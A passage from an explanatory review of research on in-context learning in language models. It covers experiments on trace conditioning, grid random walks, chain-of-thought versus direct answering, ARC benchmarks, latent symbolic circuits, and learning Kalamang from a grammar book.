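The nearest test of learning from the prompt comes from the exchange with Dehaene and Naccache, who proposed testing Claude with trace conditioning. In trace conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another after a delay. People seem to need awareness to learn across the gap but not when the stimuli overlap. Jack Lindsey, one of Gurnee's co-authors, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". The number of irrelevant words between them varied. According to Dehaene and Naccache, removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

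These results are preliminary. An ordinary induction head could handle the adjacent case, so the J-space may help with associations that simple copying can't capture. But longer gaps may also be harder, and almost any damage to a network tends to affect hard cases first.

The plum prompt would allow a more direct test. On one two-step question, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". If "color" also became active at the last arrow, after "plum", researchers could replace it with another relation and see whether the answer changed. They could then use invented labels to test whether the model had learned the rule or merely recognised it.

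The lens might miss a new rule even if the model had one. It has vectors only for concepts that correspond to a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues have developed an extension for longer words and phrases. It also shows which concepts are active, but not how they are related. For example, it can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which is a property of which, and a rule consists largely of such relations. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some readings, don't know how information gets into the J-space, and can't yet predict which tasks will need it. Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own large models, although they have released code and a demonstration for open ones.

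### A map that the model can't use

To see whether a model can reuse something that exists only in the prompt, researchers need material that training could not have supplied. Park and colleagues devised such a task in 2025. They placed unrelated words on a grid and showed models a long random walk across it, without revealing the grid itself. A smaller version might look like this:

```
Hidden grid:   fork  moon  sock
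               drum  leaf  cork
               bell  ship  wool

Prompt:        fork moon leaf drum bell ship wool cork sock ...
```

As the walk continued, the models' internal representations of the words came to match the grid, with neighbouring words closer together than distant ones. This happened even though neighbours such as "fork" and "drum" have no such connection in ordinary language.

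In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could use this map. They call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it helps cause the model's response, and "inert" if researchers can detect it but the model doesn't use it. They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2. They arranged the words on grids or lines of 16 or 25 positions.

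They first confirmed that the maps formed. One of their measures was

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average representation of word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The fraction falls as neighbours move closer together relative to other pairs. They also checked whether the distance between two representations correlated with the number of steps between the words on the grid. Both measures generally improved as the models saw more of the walk.

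In the first experiment, the models had to give a valid next step. They did this reliably when Lepori and colleagues placed the walk at the start of the model's own response, so that the model only had to continue it. When the same walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens, the models struggled. Their representations of the grid were no worse in this condition, and a longer walk didn't solve the problem.

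The second experiment required the models to use the map for a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as moving two places down. On the small grid above, these would include "fork → bell" and "moon → ship", and the model would have to answer "wool" for "sock". The walk never jumps from "sock" to "wool", so copying a step from it wouldn't help.

All four models did poorly, reaching at best about 40%, on the 16-word grid with rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, this is not much better than picking a random neighbour from the walk, which would score about 30%. That strategy would fail for the two-step rule, so 40% there shows that the models sometimes used the structure.

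When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Neither adding solved examples of the whole task nor using longer walks helped.

They also found that the models' representations of the same words reflected the grid less faithfully in the demonstrations than in the walk. Some of the map had not carried over, so the models were not simply ignoring an intact map when they applied the rule. The pattern in the walk could also arise without the model working out a layout. Neighbours on the grid often occur near each other in a random walk, so their representations will become similar if each one absorbs some information from the words around it.

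Lepori and colleagues then gave the task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. These models had some success but still could not use the new structure reliably. Written reasoning may therefore partly make up for the weakness, for instance by letting a model state the words' relative positions. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

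The contrast with Claude's J-space could be due to model size, since Lepori and colleagues' open models were probably much smaller than Sonnet 4.5. But the tasks also involved different kinds of information. "Spider" and "Spanish" are familiar concepts with names, and training has given the model many ways to use them. A word's place on an unseen grid has no name until someone supplies coordinates, and the open models improved when they were given them. If this explains the contrast, a model can readily reuse a conclusion it can express in familiar terms but has much more trouble with a structure it has met only in the prompt. Researchers could test this by applying the Jacobian lens to the grid task before and after giving a model the coordinates.

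## Does written reasoning help a model learn from examples?

If a model infers rules from demonstrations by deliberate reasoning, writing out its steps should help, since writing allows more sequential steps. Zheng and colleagues tested this on tasks where every demonstration follows one definite rule. Models usually did worse when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

### Sixteen models and nine datasets

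The experiment covered 8,594 items and 16 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Each item had 2 to 14 demonstrations followed by a new input. The models were told to give only the answer in one condition and to reason before answering in the other. Both conditions used the same demonstrations, which contained no worked reasoning.

| Dataset | Task | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
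|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of symbols | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | The same with smaller grids | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | The same with single rows | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | Supply the missing symbol in a pattern | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| SCAN | Turn English commands into action sequences | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | Translate between invented words | 20.9% | 17.2% |
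| COGS | Turn English sentences into a formal notation | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | Translate English into an artificial language | 37.7% | 34.2% |

Direct answering beat chain of thought on every dataset, by an average of 5.10 percentage points (a relative advantage of 20.42%). The relative advantage was larger on the four symbolic datasets (41.88%) than on the four textual ones (10.42%). More elaborate reasoning prompts did even worse than chain of thought. Tree-of-Thought, a prompt to imagine three experts discussing the problem, trailed direct answering by 9.64 points. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on COGS and List Function, and direct answering's lead over chain of thought grew as they added more.

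However, chain of thought did better in 16 of the 142 model-dataset pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 gained 3.4 points from it on List Function. Many of the scores were also low. No model solved more than about 17% of the ARC puzzles with or without it, so the comparison on that dataset depends on the small minority of puzzles that the models could solve.

People also do worse at some tasks when they think about them. Liu and colleagues reported in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) that chain of thought can reduce models' accuracy on such tasks. Zheng's nine datasets may not be tasks of this kind, because Zheng and colleagues tested no people and many of the rules look like ones a person would find by thinking.

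### Distance or bad reasoning?

A chain of thought typically puts 150 to 500 tokens between the demonstrations and the answer. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this distance alone did some of the harm, so they replaced the reasoning with text that had nothing to do with the task. They told six models to recite one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, or to count down to one from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer. (The exception was the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.)

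They then kept the reasoning but removed the distance it put between the demonstrations and the answer. They collected each model's chains of thought, had GPT-4o-mini delete any final answers, and put the rest at the top of that model's prompt, before the demonstrations. The model then had to answer directly. It did much better than with the reasoning in the usual place, but still worse than with no reasoning.

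So the content of the reasoning must have hurt performance too. The filler experiment also suggests this, because on MiniARC and COGS the models did better after producing filler than after reasoning about the problem, even when the filler was longer.

Distance is a slightly odd explanation for a transformer, since the demonstrations stay available however much text follows them. In Lepori and colleagues' grid experiments, a few formatting tokens were enough to make models struggle to continue a random walk. This suggests that most of the harm may come from the interruption, because the answer no longer looks like the next item in a series. But interruption can't fully explain the effect, since longer filler was worse than shorter filler. Reciting a sonnet may also have disturbed the answer because it is itself a task, unlike the blank filler that Jang and colleagues inserted for the model.

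### Finding a rule and applying it

A chain of thought can fail because the model infers the wrong rule or because it misapplies the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested rule inference and rule application separately in six models, on List Function and MiniSCAN.

In the first test, the models saw the demonstrations and had to state the rule. For List Function, they wrote it as a Python function, which the researchers ran on all the available inputs. For MiniSCAN, they described it in words, and another language model graded the descriptions, agreeing with human graders 97% of the time. In the second test, the models received the correct rule and had to apply it to the new input.

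The models were consistently better at applying rules than at finding them. On List Function, the share of items on which a model passed separate tests of both skills was close to its accuracy with a chain of thought, as we would expect if the model first states a rule and then follows it. On MiniSCAN, however, the models passed both tests on only 5.32% of items but answered 16.65% correctly with a chain of thought. At least two thirds of those correct answers therefore came on items where the model had failed one or both tests.

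Zheng and colleagues attribute the surplus to the implicit route, which can still produce the right answer when the written rule is poor. To estimate how often this happens, they checked whether the model had inferred the right rule for each correct chain-of-thought answer, and whether it also got the item right when answering directly. Answers with a wrong rule but a right direct answer were 7.5 times as common as those with a right rule but a wrong direct answer on List Function, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN.

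These ratios are indirect evidence. A correct direct answer in a separate run shows that the model can solve the item without written reasoning, but it might have solved it another way when it wrote out its reasoning. A rule that is wrong in general can also give the right output for one input. A response whose written rule and final answer disagree would be more convincing evidence.

### One list by both routes

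Zheng and colleagues print such a response, from the largest Llama 3.1 model. The item was:

```
[81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89]           → [41, 0, 89]
[43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22]          → [22]
[20, 89, 0, 53, 73]              → [53, 73]
[18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]  →
```

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so the answer is [53, 40, 93]. The model had to give its reasoning, then a Python function, then its answer. It came up with a very different rule: go through the list from left to right, and whenever a number is greater than the next one, output the next one, skipping any zero.

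Applied to the new list, that rule works as follows:

1. 18 is less than 91, so there is no output.
2. 91 is greater than 89, so output 89.
3. 89 is greater than 21, so output 21.
4. 21 is greater than 0, so skip the zero and output 53.
5. 53 is greater than 40, so output 40.
6. 40 is less than 93, so there is no output.

Following the model's own function gives [89, 21, 53, 40]. But the model answered [53, 40, 93], which is correct and can't have come from that function.

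Nobody has traced how the model produced the right list, but the mechanisms in attention heads suggest a possible explanation. Every output in the demonstrations begins with the number after the first zero, so some heads could pick out 53 in the new list. Ordinary induction heads could then copy 40, which followed 53 in the input, and 93, which followed 40. The model would then produce the right list without representing the rule in a form that it could put into words.

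The written rule also doesn't fit the first demonstration, where it gives [18, 41, 89] instead of [41, 0, 89]. A person checking their work would probably notice this and start again. Writing the rule down makes such a check possible, but this model went straight from its first guess to the answer.

In their survey of implicit reasoning, Li and colleagues suggest why writing down a first guess can make a model's answer worse. Text tends to commit a model to a single line of reasoning, while its internal states can represent several alternatives at once. If so, a model that writes down a bad rule loses some of the uncertainty that would have protected a direct answer, though it would lose less if it went back over its guesses.

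### Mistakes without explanations

Explanations that someone else puts in the prompt can also be less useful than they look. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight solved mathematics problems as examples. One problem is to find the number of calories in a box of four bags, each with 20 cookies of 20 calories. The correct answer is 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600 calories. A wrong solution finds the 400 calories in each bag, but then divides by four instead of multiplying.

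The examples came in three versions:

- the question and the correct solution
- the question, a wrong solution, an explanation of the mistake, and the correct solution
- the question, a wrong solution and the correct solution, with no explanation

The models then had to solve new problems, correct wrong solutions, or judge whether a solution was right. Examples with unexplained mistakes worked best on average:

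| Task | Advantage over correct solutions only | Advantage over explained mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Solving new problems | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Correcting a wrong solution | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Judging a solution | 5.6 points | 6.2 points |

In 88% of combinations of model, dataset and task, models did better when the prompt showed mistakes without explaining them than when it explained them. The extra length of the explanations was not the reason. Adding six more correctly solved problems to the prompt without explanations made the two prompts about equally long, and models still did better without explanations in over 80% of cases.

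Alazraki and colleagues call this implicit learning because the model has to work out for itself what went wrong. They also asked four experts to rate 300 of the models' own explanations of why a solution was right or wrong, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average rating was 0.68 for models shown only correct solutions, 0.98 for models shown mistakes without explanations, and 1.01 for models shown mistakes with explanations. Models shown unexplained mistakes could thus explain solutions almost as well as models shown explained ones. In the list example, by contrast, the model got the right answer but could not say why.

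The models wrote out their steps in every condition, and only the examples in the prompt changed. The study therefore compares two ways of presenting examples, and doesn't show whether the models learned more or less by writing out steps than they would have by answering at once. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that explanations can hurt by adding unnecessary constraints. Another possibility is that an explanation placed between the wrong solution and the right one makes the two harder to compare, much as a chain of thought separates demonstrations from an answer.

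### Does the finding hold for reasoning models?

The 16 models in Zheng's main experiment reasoned because they were prompted to. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are trained to reason at length in writing, and can propose a rule, test it and try another. Zheng and colleagues could not include these models in the main comparison because they don't answer directly, so they compared three of them with ordinary models that answered directly, on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens but did no better overall. Zheng and colleagues concluded that even long reasoning does not overcome the problem.

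That comparison mixes models from different companies and of different sizes. One pair among them is much closer, because DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3. Putting V3's scores from the main experiment next to R1's gives a different impression:

| | V3, direct answering | V3, chain of thought | R1, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC | 27.5% | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| COGS | 30.8% | 14.0% | 24.0% |
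| RAVEN | 21.1% | 9.0% | 27.6% |
| Average | 26.5% | 12.8% | 26.8% |

R1's written reasoning was twice as accurate as V3's. Much of the "curse" in these models was therefore a lack of skill at reasoning about patterns, which further training could supply. That training may also have improved R1 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of better reasoning. At the beginning of 2025, though, written reasoning with this skill only matched the accuracy of direct answering, and it used more than ten times as many tokens.

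Progress since then has been fastest on ARC, one of the datasets on which Zheng's models did worst. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark series built on these puzzles as a measure of generalisation from a few examples to new tasks. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is a more complex set.

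In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2 at high reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 0.0%. By July 2026, ARC Prize listed the GPT-5.6 series at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

These results rule out the claim that language models are generally poor at finding rules through written reasoning, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement is due to the writing. A 2026 model differs from a 2025 one in its training as well as in how long it reasons, and it may have practised on many similar puzzles. A better model might also score well when answering directly, without written reasoning.

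### One model at several settings

Scores for a single model at different reasoning efforts avoid this mixture. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort. At maximum effort, its ARC-AGI-1 score was the same and its ARC-AGI-2 score rose to 90.4%. The extra effort made little difference, but high effort already involves a good deal of written reasoning, and a score of 97.5% leaves almost no room to improve on ARC-AGI-1. These results don't include a score for Opus 5 answering without written reasoning, so they don't show how much that reasoning helps overall.

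Results for GPT-6 Astra cover a wider range of settings, but they come from ARC-AGI-3, which is a different kind of test. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions or example pairs, so the player must act to find out the rules and the goal. This is ICL only in Lampinen and colleagues' broad sense.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long conversations to fit its context window.

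| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard column, accuracy more than triples between low and maximum effort. Oddly, it is higher with no reasoning than with low effort, so more reasoning doesn't always help. In the other column, where Astra could keep its history, it learned nearly every game at any effort setting.

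One explanation is that, in the Standard version, the model uses much of the extra reasoning to rediscover what it had already found out and then lost. A result from OpenAI fits this explanation. When OpenAI retained GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations, the model scored roughly three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 and reasoned less before each action. OpenAI made both changes together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

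Even at "none", however, Astra does more than answer directly. A game takes many turns, and in the Standard version the model can write notes between them. Later passes can also draw on every earlier move and its outcome. With the Provider Adapter, the runs at "none" cost about $23,000, against $17,000 at maximum effort, so the model still used many tokens. The table shows that a model can learn unfamiliar rules without much reasoning before each move, as long as it keeps a record of what has happened.

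Astra's notes suggest what such a record contributes. They list the rules of a game in the model's own shorthand, along with the positions of objects, as in "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Astra wrote these coordinates for itself, whereas Lepori and colleagues had to put coordinates in the prompt to help their models use a grid. If the two cases are alike, writing helps partly by putting a structure that exists only in the model's internal activity into familiar terms that the model can use later.

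### Which rules gain from written steps?

Written reasoning should help most when a model can state a possible rule, check it against the demonstrations, and replace it if it doesn't fit. ARC puzzles suit this well because a wrong rule usually produces a visibly wrong grid. Chollet and colleagues say the defining theme of their 2025 competition was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises a program for one puzzle. A loop like this would have rejected Llama's false rule about the list of numbers in the first round.

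Written steps also help when a rule is easy to find but applying it takes many operations that depend on earlier results. Arithmetic is the clearest case. Claude largely maintained its performance on school mathematics when it used a chain of thought, even after Gurnee and colleagues disabled most of its J-space.

Written reasoning seems to help least when the "rule" is a collection of small conventions, which examples convey better than a description does. COGS may be such a case. It was the only one of the three datasets where R1 did worse than V3's direct answers, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the best MiniARC score of the seven models in that comparison (30.2%) but the worst COGS score (10.6%). Two models on one dataset are weak evidence, and a reasoning model might do badly on a fussy notation for other reasons. Still, the pattern fits poorly with Russin and colleagues' comparison, which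 puts ICL as a whole on the side of explicit rules, because direct ICL does relatively well here on the material that is hardest to reduce to a rule.

A model's stated rule may not describe how it learned. Direct ICL can use a regularity that the model fails to put into words, as the list example shows, and the model can also state a rule that plays no part in its answer. Wason and Evans took a similar mismatch in people's explanations on the selection task as a sign of two processes. The mismatch in Llama's response is a reason to treat direct ICL as more like the automatic process.

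It isn't a decisive reason, because a process can pass through intermediate results that a model reports badly, and Alazraki's models gave quite good reports of what they had learned. To test how much the writing matters in a given answer, an experimenter could let the model write its function for the list, replace that function with a different one, such as one that keeps everything before the first zero, and then let the model finish. If it answers [18, 91, 89, 21], the answer depends on the written rule. If it still answers [53, 40, 93], the demonstrations are overriding the replacement.

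## Do documents teach a model new skills or unlock dormant ones?

When Llama returned everything after the first zero in a list, it may have learned a new rule from three demonstrations, or it may have recognised an operation it already knew, since splitting a sequence at a marker is routine in computer code. The same question arises with longer prompts, such as the grammars, manuals and folders of working instructions that people now give models. When a model does better with such a document, it isn't obvious whether the document taught it a new skill or prompted it to use one it already had.

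### What would tell them apart

A prompt unlocks a dormant capability when it brings out a skill that is already in the weights but that the model doesn't otherwise show. It teaches a new skill when the model succeeds by using information that is in the prompt but not in the weights. The instruction "answer in French" can only unlock a skill, because the model learned all its French in training. A manual for a machine that went on sale last week teaches the model a new skill if the model then operates the machine correctly.

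Most documents do some teaching and some unlocking. To use the manual, a model has to know English and how to follow numbered steps, which it learned in training. So the question only has an answer for a particular part of the task, such as the order in which to press the buttons.

Researchers can test whether a document teaches a skill or unlocks a dormant one by changing its content. Removing the document doesn't distinguish the two, because performance drops either way. If a document full of wrong answers works as well as the correct one, the model wasn't relying on the answers. Researchers can also invent the material, so that the model can't have learned it in training. Or they can replace the document with a cue that contains no explanation, such as the name of a method. If the cue works equally well, the model already had the skill.

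### Random and flipped labels

The first experiments of this kind altered the demonstrations. Min and colleagues found that random labels reduced accuracy only slightly on classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and that accuracy stayed well above what the models achieved with no examples. The demonstrations still showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the answer format. The models could evidently already distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

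Xie and colleagues had proposed a theory that fits this result. A model trained on many kinds of text has implicitly learned many tasks, and it uses the prompt to work out which one it is facing. If θ stands for a task, the probability of an answer *y* is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

The second factor is the model's estimate of how likely each task is, given the prompt. Suppose that, before any demonstrations, a fruit and an arrow are 100 times as likely to introduce a price as a colour, and that a line such as "banana → yellow" is 50 times as likely when the task is naming colours as when it is naming prices. Two such lines multiply the odds in favour of colour by 50 × 50 = 2,500, which makes colour 25 times as likely as price. The model has identified the task by Bayesian inference without learning anything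 new about plums.

In 2023 Pan and colleagues named two things that demonstrations might do. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from training. In task learning, it learns the rule that connects inputs to labels from the demonstrations themselves. Only recognition can help when the labels are random, but when meaningless symbols replace words like "positive", the model has to learn which symbol goes with which kind of text. They found that recognition worked even in small models and gained little from larger models or more examples, whereas learning improved with both.

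In a 2023 experiment, Wei and colleagues switched the labels so that good reviews counted as negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels, while the largest gave the switched ones and so scored below chance when the researchers marked them against the true labels.

Recognition alone can't explain that result, unless rating reviews with swapped labels is itself a familiar task. But the model learned only one bit of information from the prompt, that the labels were swapped. Its ability to tell good reviews from bad ones still came from training.

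A related weakness of Xie's theory is that it works best when the list of stored tasks is short. If the list includes every short rule that a model could build from familiar parts, then choosing a rule to fit the examples is hard to distinguish from learning it. People who test hypotheses about a hidden rule also choose among rules they can already imagine.

The unlocking view remains common in teaching material. For instance, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes few-shot prompting as a way to "activate the correct part" of the knowledge in a model's parameters.

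### Is it learning at all?

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that ICL fits the mathematical definition of learning, then asks how well it works in practice. Dickson (2025), in *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think*, explains that under this definition a learner sees examples from one source and must then do well on new cases from another, such as finding a cat in a dim living room after learning to recognise cats from photographs taken in parks.

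A model that merely recognises a familiar task would also do well on new cases, and so would pass this test. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish unlocking from teaching, though some of the experiments are relevant to the question. According to Dickson, the experiments covered nine formal tasks with exact rules, such as solving mazes and checking whether one half of a string mirrors the other. The four models, including GPT-4o, made over 1.8 million predictions.

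In one condition, nonsense ("Every zumpus is a shumpus. Polly is a lorpus.") replaced the task instructions, but the examples stayed the same. With enough examples, the models did nearly as well as with proper instructions. Accuracy also kept rising with more examples, often until there were 50 to 100.

Recognising a known task should take only a handful of examples, so the slow climb suggests that the models were extracting something from the data. But their accuracy fell when new inputs differed in structure from the examples, most of all when the examples included written reasoning. The models seem to have relied on statistical regularities in the prompt that happened to correlate with the right answer. That would count as teaching under the definition above, though the models often learned a poor substitute for the rule.

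Niu et al. (2025) reach a similar middle position in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, concluding that ICL goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

### A circuit that is there before the examples

We can't tell from accuracy whether a model already had the mechanism for a task before it saw the demonstrations. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, looked for the mechanism directly. She traced Yang and colleagues' three-stage circuit for ABA and ABB puzzles, in which attention heads assign roles to words, predict the next role and fetch the matching word. Yang and colleagues had studied the circuit mainly in a large model that rarely made mistakes. Wessel chose three smaller models that need more examples, so she could watch the circuit as accuracy improved.

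The smallest, Gemma 2-2B, was right on 17% of ABA puzzles after one example, and its overall accuracy reached 93% after four and 99% after ten. Wessel detected all three stages of the circuit after one example, and largely the same heads led each stage throughout. Wessel did not find that the model brought new heads into the circuit, switched on a whole stage at some point, or dropped one strategy for another. Instead, the heads' effects grew stronger. The causal contribution of the most important head in the second stage rose from 0.9 after one example to 7.4 after ten.

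Wessel tested whether the weak circuit worked by recording the heads' outputs on prompts with ten examples and inserting those outputs while the model processed prompts with one example or none.

| Examples in the prompt | Rule | Normal accuracy | With outputs from a ten-example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | ABA | 17% | 88% |
| One | ABB | 57% | 93% |
| None | ABA | 1% | 56% |
| None | ABB | 8% | 73% |

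In one experiment, a researcher gave the model an unfinished line with no examples and replaced the outputs of only 16 of its 208 heads. The model completed the line with the first word when the replacement outputs came from an ABA prompt, and with the second when they came from an ABB prompt. Inserting only the third stage's outputs raised ABA accuracy to just 18%, so the heads weren't simply carrying over a finished answer.

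A function vector, built from the heads' average outputs, had an even larger effect. Adding it to a prompt without examples raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also disabled the third-stage heads, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector supplied the rule, but the model needed its own third-stage heads to apply it. Wessel concludes that demonstrations are input to a computation that the weights already contain.

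Without examples, an unfinished line such as "shoe ^ cloud ^" has no right answer, because nothing in it indicates which rule applies. The 1% accuracy on these prompts therefore reflects a missing instruction rather than a missing skill, and the inserted outputs supplied that instruction. The result for one example is more informative. One complete ABA line rules out ABB, yet Gemma usually failed, and stronger signals in the same heads corrected most of the failures.

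In this task, the model could already complete patterns, and the demonstrations supplied the choice of pattern. That choice wasn't in the weights, since the same model can follow either pattern. Whether this counts as unlocking depends on how general the circuit is. Choosing among a few patterns of repetition is recognition, but a circuit that can represent a wide range of rules is a mechanism for learning, which any learner needs before it can learn anything. Wessel found similar growth on letter-string puzzles that can't be solved by copying, such as "a b c" becoming "a b d", but says it remains open whether the result extends to richer reasoning. The study is a workshop paper on small models, and its method identifies only the heads that respond differently to the two rules.

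### A language from one book

A long document can give a model far more information than it needs to choose between patterns it already knows. The best-known test uses Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues gave models a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

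Kalamang was very unlikely to have been in the models' training data, so they seemed to be learning it from the grammar book. A grammar book contains both explanations of the rules and examples that pair Kalamang sentences with English ones. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested each part separately on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using a stricter score that also takes account of word order. The examples and word pairs made up less than a fifth of the text.

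| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's explanations added nothing to its examples for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues found that the gap shrank to 0.7 points when they presented the same examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence.

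They also found that the proportion of test-sentence words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well. This would explain why the explanations helped when nothing else was available, since chapters about Kalamang grammar inevitably mention Kalamang words. The rules themselves seem to have made little difference. For Nepali and Guarani, which were in the models' training data, explanations alone usually lowered the scores slightly or left them unchanged, though some of the drops in Guarani were large.

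These results count against learning from stated rules, but they are good evidence that documents can teach a model something new. Unlocking dormant skills could not give a model the Kalamang word for "fish". Gemini learned such words from the examples and used them in sentences that the book doesn't contain.

Translation may be a poor test of grammar, because a translation can score some points with the right words in the wrong order but almost none with good grammar and the wrong words. So Aycock and colleagues tried two tasks in which grammar matters more: picking a real Kalamang sentence over a scrambled version, and labeling the parts of each word with their meanings and grammatical functions. The book's explanations didn't help much with these either. Adding a short summary of Kalamang's features, such as its word order, to the examples did help a little, raising accuracy on the scrambled-sentence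 task by up to three percentage points.

People tend to learn such skills best from worked examples with explanations. Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that language models instead learn to translate better from plain sentence pairs. This may be because such pairs look more like the data developers use to train models to follow instructions.

### When stated rules do help

In 2025 Marmonier and colleagues reached a different conclusion using languages they constructed by systematically disguising French or Latin. This let them control every rule and ensure that no model had seen the languages before. Models did translate better when given explanations of the relevant grammatical rules, although the benefit shrank as the rules became more complex. Training on worked chains of thought improved performance further, but the gains carried over poorly to unfamiliar or more complicated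 kinds of grammar.

The two findings are compatible. To use a rule in the Kalamang grammar, a model had to find it among hundreds of pages written for linguists, recognize that it applied to the sentence, and apply it. With a constructed language, researchers can present the relevant rule by itself. Models given the whole book could therefore have failed because they didn't find the right rule.

Experiments on Zhuang, a language of southern China, support this explanation. Chen Zhang and colleagues, also in 2025, divided a grammar into individual rules, each with sentences that tested it, so that they could examine finding and applying rules separately. Finding the right rule was a main bottleneck. Models could apply simple rules they were given, but had trouble with complex ones. The researchers then rewrote the rules as short computer functions. A rule about where adjectives go, for instance,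 might become a function that takes a noun and an adjective and returns them in the right order. The models became better at both steps, and translation scores rose by 13.1%.

The code contained the same grammar as the prose, so the new format can't have taught the models more Zhuang. It presumably helped because models have had a lot of practice reading and following code. Coordinates had a similar effect in Lepori and colleagues' grid experiments. A document may teach best when it presents new content in a form that lets the model use a skill it already has.

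*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark with the widest range of new content. Experts wrote 500 documents containing information that models were unlikely to have seen. They invented the information, altered known facts or drew on obscure specialist sources. One document describes the control software of a fictional drone company, and the model has to turn an operator's requests into valid commands. Others contain an imaginary country's laws, or measurements from which the model has to infer a physical law.

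Without the documents, the one model tested solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Because experts had made up much of the content, this is clearer evidence than any label experiment that documents can teach a model something new. But the teaching was unreliable. Models often failed because they did not use information in the document, and the average fell to 11.8% on tasks where they had to infer laws from data or work within a simulated environment.

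GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, so the scores are probably out of date. But cleverer prompting didn't easily fix the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods gave only limited gains over placing the whole document in the prompt. A low score can also have several causes, and *CLBench-V* (2026), a version of the benchmark with charts, maps and scanned pages, tests for them separately. Its easiest level tests whether a model can find the evidence, the next whether it can apply a new piece of information, and the hardest whether it can acquire and transfer a body of new knowledge.

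### Instruction files for agents

The documents people most often write for models are instructions for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and editing files. A "skill" here is a folder with a written procedure and sometimes scripts or reference material. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills and tested how much good ones help.

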